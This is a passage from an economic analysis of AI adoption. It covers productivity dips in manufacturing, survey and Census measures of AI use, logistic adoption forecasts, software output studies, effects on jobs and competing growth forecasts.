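| Between plants with and without a reported lack of AI expertise | 2021 | about −44% |
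| Within the same firm over time | 2012 and 2017 | about −2% |

In the raw data, plants that used AI produced more than others. The difference became negative only after McElheran and colleagues controlled for size, industry, equipment, management and other digital technology. This could mean that AI reduced productivity, or that struggling plants were more likely to try it. By some of their measures, plants that used AI in 2021 had done slightly worse beforehand. There is also a loss when each firm is compared with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between firms, but firms may have turned to AI because they were getting into trouble.

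The 44% estimate relies on a factor assumed to affect plants' productivity only by making them use more AI. McElheran and colleagues used whether plant managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Plants whose managers didn't name it used about 8% more AI and were less productive. The method attributes the whole productivity gap to that small difference in AI use, so even a slight flaw in the assumption would produce a large error. In two groups of plants where expertise made no difference to AI use, it made no significant difference to productivity either, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

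The estimate also applies only to plants that would not have adopted AI without the expertise, about 3% of the sample. These plants were less digitised than average and less often at their firm's headquarters, so they may have had worse data and less support. An early loss of 1 to 2% is more plausible for manufacturing generally. McElheran and colleagues described their results as causal evidence in an earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, but in the December 2025 version they say that they don't aim for definitive causal estimates.

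McElheran and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to disruption rather than mismeasurement. As plants used more AI, unfinished goods piled up between production steps, the number of robots rose and the number of workers fell. Plants at least 25 years old lost the most productivity. Many of them also dropped routines that had helped them run well, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers. McElheran and colleagues estimate that dropping these routines explains about half of the older plants' productivity loss. They divide one percentage loss by another to get that share, but percentage losses compound, and a calculation that allows for this gives about a third.

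The older plants were losing a hidden asset, their working routines, whereas firms in the J-curve equation build up hidden assets while their measured productivity is low. Correcting for intangible assets would therefore not necessarily make the older plants' performance look better.

Some businesses recovered. Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still in the data in 2021 had grown faster than others in sales, employment and output per worker. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity over the four years. Firms that focused on new products and markets had smaller early losses, while a focus on low costs made no significant difference.

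The evidence for recovery leaves out businesses that closed, so it is weaker than the evidence for the early losses. If AI contributed to some of those failures, the growth of the survivors exaggerates its benefits. McElheran and colleagues also don't know exactly when each firm adopted AI and can't say when the gains began to exceed the losses.

### A coming rise or a failed technology

Low productivity now could precede a rise, or it could mean that the technology doesn't work. If the firm in the example had spent its ten hours on a useless redesign, it would still have reported 90 units, and 0.90 would have been its true productivity. The correction adds ten units on the assumption that the redesign is worth the ten hours spent on it, which nobody knows until later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the rival view, associated with the economist Robert Gordon, that optimism about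 current technology is unfounded.

A technology can also work well and still raise growth only for a while. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, give the example of the light bulb, which stopped adding to growth once every workplace had one. They think generative AI has the features of a general-purpose technology, but accept that it may prove no more important than earlier information technology.

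Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest a test: if investment in a technology creates few hidden assets, the technology is not general-purpose, at least at that time. Finding few hidden assets would be evidence against a coming rise in productivity, but finding many would not confirm one, since firms also spend heavily on projects that fail, and investors' optimism alone can raise share prices. What happens after firms adopt the technology is better evidence.

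| Observation | If a rise is coming | If the technology has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopted in the same year, including those that later close | Productivity ends up above that of similar firms without the technology | Productivity stays the same or lower |
| Firms that adopt later | Early losses shrink as suppliers and consultants gain experience | Early losses stay as large as before |
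| Firms that have used it for several years | They extend it to more of their work | They return to their old processes |
| Growth of complementary spending slows | Measured productivity rises above its old trend | Measured productivity only returns to its old trend |

The last row matters because output rebounds somewhat in either case. A firm that gives up on a useless redesign moves its ten hours back to production and makes 100 units again, up 11% from 90. Only a rise above the original 100 is evidence that the spending created something.

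The manufacturing data partly meet the first test. The younger firms' growth is what one would expect if productivity were going to rise, but the data leave out businesses that closed. The older plants may need more time, or AI may not suit them.

A longer dip also needs a larger payoff. At 5% interest, a firm that loses ten units for one year needs a permanent gain of half a unit a year to break even. If it loses ten units a year for ten years, it needs a permanent gain of 6.3 units a year. After twenty years of such losses, it would need 16.5 units a year, more than the 15 that the firm in the example gained.

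## How widely and how deeply AI is used

By autumn 2026, about a quarter of American firms and nearly half of American workers were using AI, but only about 6% of working hours involved it. These figures can all be right because a firm counts as an adopter even if only one department uses a chatbot to draft advertisements, and a worker counts even if he uses AI only once a month.

### Four measures of use

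The broadest measure is the share of people who use AI at all. Economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. According to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), the share of adults who used generative AI rose from 45% in August 2024 to 62% in May 2026.

Some estimates of AI use include people who only live with someone who uses it. In June 2025, the US Census Bureau asked adults whether anyone in their household had used AI in the past two months, and 57% said yes. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) presents this as 57% of Americans having used AI, but a parent who hadn't used it could have answered yes because their teenager had.

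Far fewer people use AI frequently than use it at all. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53% of American employees used it at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. Daily use reached 44% in technology companies, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, but was between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries. Most surveys show use at work still rising, but Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* includes one by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues that recorded a fall.

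The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?* uses workers' own estimates from the Real-Time Population Survey. By these estimates, generative AI assisted 4.1% of all working hours in 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, and saved workers 2.2% of their hours. Since 45% of workers used AI for their jobs, the average user had its help for about 14% of their working hours, or five and a half hours in a 40-hour week, up from about 12% in 2024. Most of the growth in assisted hours therefore came from more people using AI, rather than from more hours per user.

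Economists can also measure how deeply a firm uses AI by counting the business functions that use it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed extra questions the Census Bureau asked firms between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 18% used AI in at least one function. Of these firms, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy, and IT. About 8% of all firms therefore used AI in four or more.

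Use is just as limited across individual tasks. Bick and his colleagues showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones AI regularly helped them with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI for something. But fewer than 3% of tasks had adoption rates above 50% among the workers who perform them, and none had a rate above 70%.

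Common forecasts of which jobs suit AI predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use it, but only 17% did, probably because they handle private records. People who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did. This may be because users learn from experience, but the most enthusiastic people also tend to start first.

### The Census Bureau's changing question

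The longest regular record of AI use by American firms comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks, the Bureau sends it to about 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in its sample, so each business receives it every twelve weeks. The Bureau has changed its question about AI twice, which splits the results into three series (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026).

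| What firms had used in the last two weeks | First result | Last result |
|---|---|---|
| AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7%, September 2023 | about 10%, October 2025 |
| AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3%, mid-November 2025 | 24.6%, early October 2026 |
| "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI | 24.2%, mid-October 2026 | 25.0%, 1 November 2026 |

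The figures in the first row come from Esposito and Zhang. The others come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, in which a consultant reprints the Bureau's results.

A bakery that used AI to write advertisements, but not to make bread, could reasonably have answered no to the original question and yes to the broader one. The jump from 10% to 17% therefore came mostly from a change in what firms reported rather than from new adopters, as the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) points out. Adoption rose about 2.7-fold under the original question and 1.4-fold under the broader one, which multiply to a little under fourfold. Comparing 3.7% with 24.6% directly gives a more than sixfold rise in three years because it includes the jump between the two questions.

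The Bureau introduced the term "Super Intelligence" in October 2026 because of an executive order. The new term seems to have made little difference to the results so far, though two readings are too few to be sure. The results had previously moved by more without any change of wording, such as when they fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between late January and early February.

The Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and their answers have been fairly accurate. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use it, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that a similar share were using it at the end of June. Among the firms that Bonney and colleagues studied, 22% expected to use AI within six months, and the Bureau's figure for actual use in late June 2026 was 21.7%.

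### Why other counts of firms are higher

Ramp, a corporate card provider, estimates AI adoption from its customers' spending. In September 2026, more than half of the businesses in its index paid for an AI product, about twice the share in the Census survey. Ramp's figure is probably higher because its customers use more software than the average American firm. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) warns that Ramp's method misses free tools and AI features inside other software, but both omissions would make the figure too low, so they can't explain the gap.

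Results also depend on whether each firm or each employee counts equally. Most American firms are small, and small firms use AI less. According to Willison's averages for the six surveys up to early October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of firms in each size group below 50 employees.

Suppose nine firms have ten employees each and a tenth has 110. If only the largest uses AI, the adoption rate is 10% of firms, but that firm has 55% of the employees. Weighting by employment in this way raised Bonney and colleagues' figure for AI adoption from 18% to 32%. The higher figure is the share of employees who worked for a firm that used AI, whether or not they used it themselves.

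The share of employees whose organisations use AI is easy to confuse with the share of organisations that use it. In August 2026, 49% of the employees Gallup surveyed said their organisation had integrated AI. Gallup's commentary reports this as 49% of organisations, which would be a much larger claim because so many firms are tiny.

Weighting does not resolve every disagreement. Bonney and colleagues found that 41% of employment was in firms where at least some workers used AI. At about the same time, 41% to 43% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. Both figures could be right if almost every employee of those firms used AI, which is implausible, or if use was much higher among government employees and self-employed people, whom the Census survey does not cover. It seems more likely that some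 managers don't know about their employees' use of chatbots, or that people who answer online surveys use AI more than others do.

### Computers and the internet at the same age

The share of American workers who used generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in mid-2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026. To judge whether this is fast, Esposito and Zhang compare it with answers to census questions about earlier technologies. The share of workers who used a computer at work was 25% in 1984, 37% in 1989 and 46% in 1993. For the internet, the share was 16% in 1997 and 42% in 2001.

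They count from the first usable product, which for AI they take to be GPT-2. By that count, AI adoption reached 45% after seven years. The internet took about as long to reach a similar level, and the computer took 16 years. Since GPT-2 is a debatable starting point, the table shows how the comparison changes with other dates.

| Starting point | AI, years to 45% | Computers, years to 46% | Internet, years to 42% |
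|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012; microprocessor, 1971; TCP/IP, 1983 | 13.5 | 22 | 18 |
| GPT-2, 2019; Apple II, 1977; commercial internet, 1995 | 7 | 16 | 6 |
| ChatGPT, 2022; IBM PC, 1981; commercial internet, 1995 | 3.5 | 12 | 6 |

AI spread faster than computers whichever of these dates we count from. It also spread faster than the internet if we count from ChatGPT's release, but not if we count from GPT-2's.

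Comparing the yearly rise in use avoids having to choose a starting date for each technology. The share of workers using AI rose by about seven percentage points a year from 2024 to 2026. Use of the internet at work rose by about 6.5 points a year from 1997 to 2001, and use of computers by just over two points a year from 1984 to 1993. So AI has spread among workers about as fast as the internet did and about three times as fast as computers. AI had an advantage over both, since most people who tried ChatGPT already had a computer or phone and an internet connection. A fast rise can also stop early, as the internet's did. The share of workers using it was still 42% in 2003.

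Esposito and Zhang note that 24% of firms used AI in October 2026, close to the 25% of workers who used computers in 1984. But a share of firms is not comparable with a share of workers, and neither figure measures how deeply people use the technology.

They also report that electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after the Niagara transmission line opened. The nearest equivalent figure for AI is that it assisted 6.3% of working hours seven years after GPT-2's release. The comparison is loose because the first figure covers factories and the second covers the whole economy, but it doesn't suggest that AI is used more intensively than electricity was at a similar stage.

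### Fitting a curve to the Census results

The logistic curve allows a rough estimate of how long adoption by firms might take. If every firm eventually adopts, the quantity ln(F / (1 − F)) rises by *b* each year, where *F* is the share of firms that have adopted. On the broader question, *F* was about 17% in November 2025 and 24% eleven months later:

b = [ln(0.24/0.76) − ln(0.17/0.83)] / (11/12) = 0.433 / 0.917 ≈ 0.47

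At that rate, adoption would take 4.39/0.47, or about nine years, to rise from 10% to 90% of firms. Half of all firms would be using AI by early 2029, and 90% by late 2033. The results from the original question, 3.7% and 10% about two years apart, give a similar *b* of 0.51.

The estimate changes a lot if some firms never adopt. With a lower ceiling, 24% is further along the curve, so *b* must be higher to fit the same two points.

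| Share of firms that eventually adopt | *b* | Years from 10% to 90% of that ceiling | Predicted share, October 2027 | Predicted share, October 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.47 | 9.3 | 34% | 45% |
| 50% | 0.64 | 6.9 | 32% | 38% |
| 30% | 1.22 | 3.6 | 28% | 29% |

All three curves pass through both points. A forecaster who assumed that every firm would adopt would expect nearly a decade of growth, while one who assumed a 30% ceiling would expect growth to be almost over by the end of 2027.

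The readings between the two points count against a ceiling as low as 30%, but they can't distinguish 50% from 100%. Growth sped up during 2026, whereas a 30% ceiling would mean that adoption had already passed its halfway mark in 2025 and growth should have slowed. When the 24 readings on the broader question are split into three equal periods, their averages are 17.9%, 19.9% and 22.9%. The curves for ceilings of 50% and 100% differ by about a tenth of a percentage point in the middle of the period, far less than the usual movement from one survey to the next.

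Small errors in the two points would also change the estimate. If the true shares were 18% and 23%, adoption by every firm would take about 13 years on the same definition, and if they were 16% and 25%, it would take about seven. The assumption that *b* stays constant is doubtful too, since better or cheaper AI systems could raise it and an expensive failure could lower it.

Senior executives in seven countries gave more cautious forecasts between May and July 2026. On balance, only 4% of firms expected to start using AI over the next three years, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and firms in most of the countries expected their use of generative AI to fall. Such surveys find much higher current adoption than the Census survey does, so they may include fewer firms that have yet to start using AI. Executives may also be poor at predicting three years ahead, even if firms' six-month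 plans have been reliable.

Even if the nine-year estimate is right, it covers only how long firms take to start using AI, not how long AI will take to reach most of their work.

### Differences between countries

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compared countries by their use of Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot. It divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means that the two shares are equal.

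| Country | Claude use relative to working-age population, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Israel | 7.0 |
| Singapore | 4.6 |
| South Korea | 3.7 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.20 |

Singapore's use of Claude per working-age person was about 23 times Nigeria's. People in richer countries generally used Claude more, and for a wider range of work. In India, more than half of all use was for writing software, compared with about a third worldwide. Economists found the same pattern for computers, which reached poor countries quickly but continued to be used much less there. These figures cover only Claude, however, and a country's figure could be low because its people prefer a competing chatbot.

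American workers are more likely than European workers to use AI, but surveys of firms have suggested the opposite. The St. Louis Fed attributes the discrepancy to the firm surveys' questions. European statisticians ask whether a firm uses any of eight listed technologies for any purpose, while the Census Bureau used to ask only about AI used in production. About 7% of American firms used AI in production in early 2025, compared with an average of 4% in the European Union.

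European firms were five times as likely to use AI for any purpose as to use it for production. The St. Louis Fed applied that ratio to the United States and estimated that 34% of American firms used AI for some purpose in early 2025, and 45% by October. But when the Census Bureau broadened its question beyond production in November, only 17% of firms reported using AI. The St. Louis Fed suggests that American firms might report more use if the Bureau listed specific technologies, as European statisticians do. That is possible, but the European ratio clearly does not hold for the question American firms were asked, so it is still uncertain whether they are ahead of European firms.

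### What user counts and revenue miss

AI companies' figures are often more recent than surveys, but they are a poor guide to diffusion within firms. A chatbot's user count includes students and retired people, and adding up several companies' counts double-counts people who use more than one chatbot. An employee who uses a personal account at work counts as a user even if her firm has not adopted AI.

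Revenue can rise without any new adopters if existing customers use more, pay higher prices or add a second supplier. In Ramp's data, the share of businesses that paid OpenAI levelled off after 2025, while the share that paid Anthropic rose sharply in early 2026 and overtook OpenAI's. Some of Anthropic's new customers must never have paid for AI before, but others were probably already paying OpenAI.

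*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measures use of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces. The researchers were all employees or paid contractors of OpenAI. Between June 2025 and March 2026, total output rose sevenfold, while output among firms that had adopted the product by June 2025 rose nearly fourfold. If output in June 2025 was 100 units, the total rose by 600 and these existing customers' output rose by almost 300, about half the growth.

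This shows that those firms used AI more intensively, but not how widely its use spread within them. One software team that starts using AI to generate long programs can account for more tokens than hundreds of colleagues who use it to draft emails. Token counts can also rise because a model writes longer answers, without any increase in useful work.

Use is also very uneven between firms. According to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), the 10% of firms that used its products most generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms. If ten firms had equal numbers of users and one of them used 8.3 times as much as each of the others, it would generate 48% of all the tokens. If that firm then doubled its use, the total would rise by almost half, even if no new firms adopted AI and the other nine used it no more than before.

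## What AI use has done to output and jobs, and what growth forecasts assume

Software developers who adopt AI write far more code but release only somewhat more software, and total use of newly released apps has not risen. Across other industries, nearly two thirds of organisations in one large survey report no effect on profits. The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is among young workers in a few occupations. Forecasts of AI's contribution to yearly growth range from less than 0.1 to almost 2 percentage points, and roughly half of the difference comes from assumptions about adoption.

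### From writing code to releasing software

Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before merging them into a program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. By April 2026, each active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

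AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues analysed the 564 developers, out of 802 in their data, who had been active for at least three months. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for company-wide trends by using colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and was 46% higher at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average increases of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods may understate the effect, because they treat the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 as part of a general time trend rather than an effect of AI.

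The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. AI raised output by 44% in repositories started since 2022, while the 12% increase in older ones was not statistically significant. Electric motors also brought gains soonest in new factories. However, the newer repositories also used more modern technology, so their age may not explain the difference.

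Human review did not keep pace with the number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from 19% to 84%. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests there was no sudden drop in quality, but faults that make a program hard to maintain can take years to show up.

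This company was an unusually favourable place for AI, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure what the code is worth. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compared the two over the following 30 weeks. The table shows the changes in weeks 21 to 30. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of a program that its developers publish for use.

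| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside a developer | Agents that work alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | +30% |

The last column adds up effects on different groups of developers at different times, so nobody observed the same people nearly tripling their commits. Line counts also exaggerate the gain because AI agents write verbose code. But the gain still shrinks from commits to releases, and that decline doesn't depend on code length.

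People may also adopt a tool just when they are about to work harder. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. That is well below the 109% rise for agents that work alongside a developer, but it suggests some of the measured gain could come from the timing of adoption.

### Why more code adds so few releases

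Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing or testing. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (zero would mean that a stage needs them in fixed proportions). In simplified form:

output of a stage = (0.75 × input^−3 + 0.25 × effort^−3)^(−1/3)

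Input and effort are both set to 1 before adoption. Autocomplete multiplies lines of code by 3.28. If human effort stays the same, the next stage, the number of files changed, rises by 54%. Applying the formula to each later stage gives a 9% rise in releases, close to the measured 10%. In this model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, so autocomplete has already produced nearly all the increase in releases that faster code-writing alone can produce. Any further increase would have to come from more human effort or from AI that helps with the later stages.

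Agents do help with later stages, which may be why they raise releases by more than autocomplete does. But the model is rough. It assumes that the relationship between input and effort is the same at every stage, and Demirer and colleagues chose its two parameters to fit only five results.

The two studies suggest different reasons why the gains grow over time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers gained more as they accumulated experience with AI. On GitHub, the gains of early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, jumped when Anthropic released a better model. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that better models matter more than experience. If they are right, a firm that adopts today could get most of the gain at once, but if experience matters more, each new adopter will need months to catch up. We can't tell which matters more from the company's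 data, because use of AI rose steeply in the same months as new models came out.

### From releases to users

Between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps appeared each month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 appeared in April 2026. The number of new Android apps had been falling for years, but recovered from about 42,000 a month in January 2025 to 60,000 by mid-2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser also increased. But the total ratings or downloads that each month's new products received in their first three months did not rise in any of the three stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

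Demirer and colleagues suggest that the additional apps may be poor or that users may not have found them yet, but they can't tell which from their data. If users haven't found them, the apps are innovations that have not yet diffused, and AI has shortened the time to the first sale but not the time to widespread use. The figures also leave out software that companies write for themselves and improvements to existing apps, so they are a weak guide to the total value of what programmers now produce.

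### Profits

The consultancy McKinsey surveys organisations about AI every year. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. But according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press report on the survey, only 37% of respondents attributed any of their operating profit to AI, almost the same as the year before.

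The 37% is a share of respondents and doesn't measure how much they gained. A company whose gain from AI grew from 0.1% to 5% of its profits would count the same in both years. Respondents also estimated the effect themselves, and few companies can separate it from everything else that changed.

Profits are an incomplete measure of productivity. If every translation agency halves its costs and competition then halves its prices, customers receive the gain and the agencies' profits may not change. The flat share suggests that few companies began to profit from AI during the year, but AI may still have made others more productive.

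### Jobs

Managers have overestimated how soon AI would let them reduce staff. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to cut their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, 14% of those whose organisations used AI said it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* and IDM. Still, 39% now expect a cut in the coming year.

Experiments had suggested a larger effect. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *AI and jobs* and found productivity gains of about 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments. But more than 70% of the experiments tested simple, well-defined tasks. A worker who spends a tenth of the week on such a task and finishes it in 30% less time saves only 3% of the week.

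*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found average time savings of about that size in Denmark. The study linked a survey of about 25,000 workers, in 11 occupations that seemed well suited to AI, to official records of pay and hours. Esposito and Zhang report that the results rule out effects on pay or hours larger than 2% two years after workers adopted AI. The Danish records are more reliable than managers' impressions, but they concern chatbots rather than the agents of 2026. The study could also miss people whom firms never hired, because it compares only workers who had jobs.

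The main evidence of harm concerns young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. In the November 2025 version of their study, they reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations. The fall was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace work rather than to assist with it. In their August 2026 update, the gap was 19%. Revelio Labs, which tracks online career profiles, applied the same design to its own data and found a gap of 20% for the youngest workers in August 2026, but only 7% for workers of all ages.

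A relative fall of 16% can occur without any fall in employment. If employment in exposed occupations had stayed at 100 while it grew from 100 to 119 elsewhere, the gap would be 16%. AI is also not the only possible cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Payroll in computer systems design has been falling since late 2022, when hardly any firms were using generative AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits all of a firm's staff equally, but not of one that leads firms to stop hiring junior programmers in particular.

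By contrast, Revelio reported that firms that had adopted AI were adding staff faster than those that hadn't, though growing firms may be more willing to try new technology. Esposito and Zhang compared 72 American industries from late 2022 to early 2026. In industries one standard deviation more exposed to language models, existing workplaces lost 1.1 percentage points more employment, with a standard error of 1.9. This estimate is compatible with no effect, but also with a loss of more than four points.

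The results for young workers and for whole industries can both be right. If 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations make up 2% of an industry's staff, a 16% fall in their numbers reduces its total staff by 0.3%, which is far too small a change to show up in the comparison of industries. AI may therefore have made it harder for some graduates to find a first job while leaving total employment almost unchanged.

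### Why the speed of adoption matters for jobs

Esposito and Zhang built a model to estimate how large a fall in employment should be visible by now. In the model, firms give a task to AI when computing and human checking together cost less than doing it by hand. Computing then becomes 50% more efficient, and starting a new project takes founders up to 25% less effort.

Greater efficiency has two opposing effects on the hours of work firms hire. Each product takes less work to make, but lower costs let firms sell more and launch new products. If firms could expand sales at once, the two effects would nearly cancel out. Esposito and Zhang assume instead that finding customers and reorganising production take time, and that sales of existing products take about three and a half years to get halfway to their new level.

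| How the efficiency gain arrives | How fast existing products expand | Largest fall in hired hours | Years until hours recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | At once | 0.07% | 4.1 |
| At once | Half the gap in 3.5 years | 4.6% | 3.0 |
| Over seven years | Half the gap in 3.5 years | 0.23% | 6.8 |

When the gain arrives at once, firms immediately need 4.75% fewer hours for the same output, and add back only a fraction of those hours to develop new products. When it arrives over seven years, sales have time to grow after each small saving, so the gap between hours saved and hours added stays small. With other assumptions about how fast products expand, the fall over seven years is still no more than 0.6%.

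American payrolls did not suddenly drop by 4.6% up to the first quarter of 2026, which rules out a sudden gain of the size in the model. But the data can't distinguish the seven-year case from no effect at all, because a fall of 0.23% in about 160 million jobs is fewer than 400,000 jobs over nearly four years, and normal fluctuations in employment would hide it.

Surveys already show that firms are adopting AI gradually, so ruling out the sudden case adds fairly little. The 4.6% figure also depends on the assumed 50% gain, and the data would not exclude a much smaller sudden gain. The model does not establish that jobs will recover in the long run. Hired hours end up 0.3% higher after 15 years in the main seven-year case, but about 0.5% lower with a sudden gain if people choose more leisure as their incomes rise. The model is most useful for showing that the same technology can cause a visible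 slump in employment or almost none, depending on how fast it spreads.

### New firms

If AI creates jobs, many of them may be in firms that don't exist yet. Between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, new American firms added an average of 2.8 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net average of about one million a year. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later had 42% of all payroll jobs. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that these figures don't show what computers contributed. New firms can only add jobs in their first year because they start with none, so they tend to account for much of the job creation in any period.

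Two studies that compare industries have linked AI to the creation of new firms. Edoardo Marchesi and Sixun Tang found that firm formation rose by more than 10% after ChatGPT's release in industries where AI can help most with the tasks of starting a business. Jan Bena, Bo Bian and Mariassunta Giannetti found about 20% more startups in industries with more exposure to AI, though the new firms were smaller than usual. But in official data up to early 2026, newly opened workplaces had not added more jobs in industries more exposed to AI than in others.

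Some of the new activity may not involve employees. The number of American businesses without employees grew by 1.56 million in 2024, or 5.1%, more than twice as fast as the year before. Most such businesses are part-time, and the count doesn't show whether AI was the reason for them.

Delays in recording new work can also make job losses look larger than they are. When Esposito and Zhang assumed that new work takes one to three years to appear in payroll statistics, the true fall of 0.23% in the seven-year case showed up as a fall of 0.6 to 1.0%.

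### What growth forecasts assume

Most forecasts of AI's effect on productivity multiply three numbers: the share of work that AI could help with, the share of that work for which firms will actually use it, and the saving when they do. The economist Daron Acemoglu set the pattern in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that using it would be worthwhile for 23% of those within ten years, and that it would then save 27% of labour costs, or about 14.4% of total costs:

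20% × 23% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

Total factor productivity would therefore be at most 0.66% higher after ten years, a gain of less than 0.07 percentage points a year. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, where paying people to do a small task was often cheaper than building a system for it. That figure may be too low for language models, which one developer can sell to millions of customers for many tasks.

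In 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that generative AI could substantially affect 40% of the economy, with labour savings starting at about 25% and rising to 40%. The group expected AI to raise output by 1.5% by 2035, with its effect on yearly growth peaking at 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), estimated that AI would add half a percentage point to yearly growth. He called this "very much a guess" and gave slow adopters as one reason his estimate wasn't higher.

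Anthropic produced a much higher estimate in November 2025. It had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI, and put the average time saving at about 80%. Anthropic calculated that American labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year if the whole economy adopted AI within ten years. The calculation leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the results after the conversation, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high figure.

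| Forecast | Saving on affected work | Adoption | Extra yearly growth, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 27% of labour costs | 23% of suitable tasks in ten years | 0.07 (total factor productivity) |
| Penn Wharton | 25%, rising to 40%, of labour costs | gradual | about 0.15 on average to 2035 (output) |
| Cowen | not specified | slow, but faster than electricity | 0.5 (output) |
| Anthropic | 80% of working time | complete in ten years | 1.8 (labour productivity) |

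The lowest figure, Acemoglu's, measures total factor productivity, while the highest, Anthropic's, measures labour productivity. If labour accounts for 60% of costs, Anthropic's 1.8 points of labour productivity correspond to about 1.1 points of total factor productivity, about 16 times Acemoglu's estimate. Acemoglu assumes that firms will use AI for 23% of the suitable tasks within ten years. If they used it for all of them, his estimate would be 4.3 times as high, at 0.29 points a year. The remaining gap, a factor of almost four, comes from different assumptions about how much work AI can affect and how much it saves. In proportional terms, adoption therefore accounts for about half of the disagreement.

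Slower adoption alone can also turn a high forecast into a moderate one. Anthropic's assumptions imply a total gain of roughly 18%. If adoption took 40 years rather than ten, that gain would add about 0.45 points a year, slightly less than Cowen's guess.

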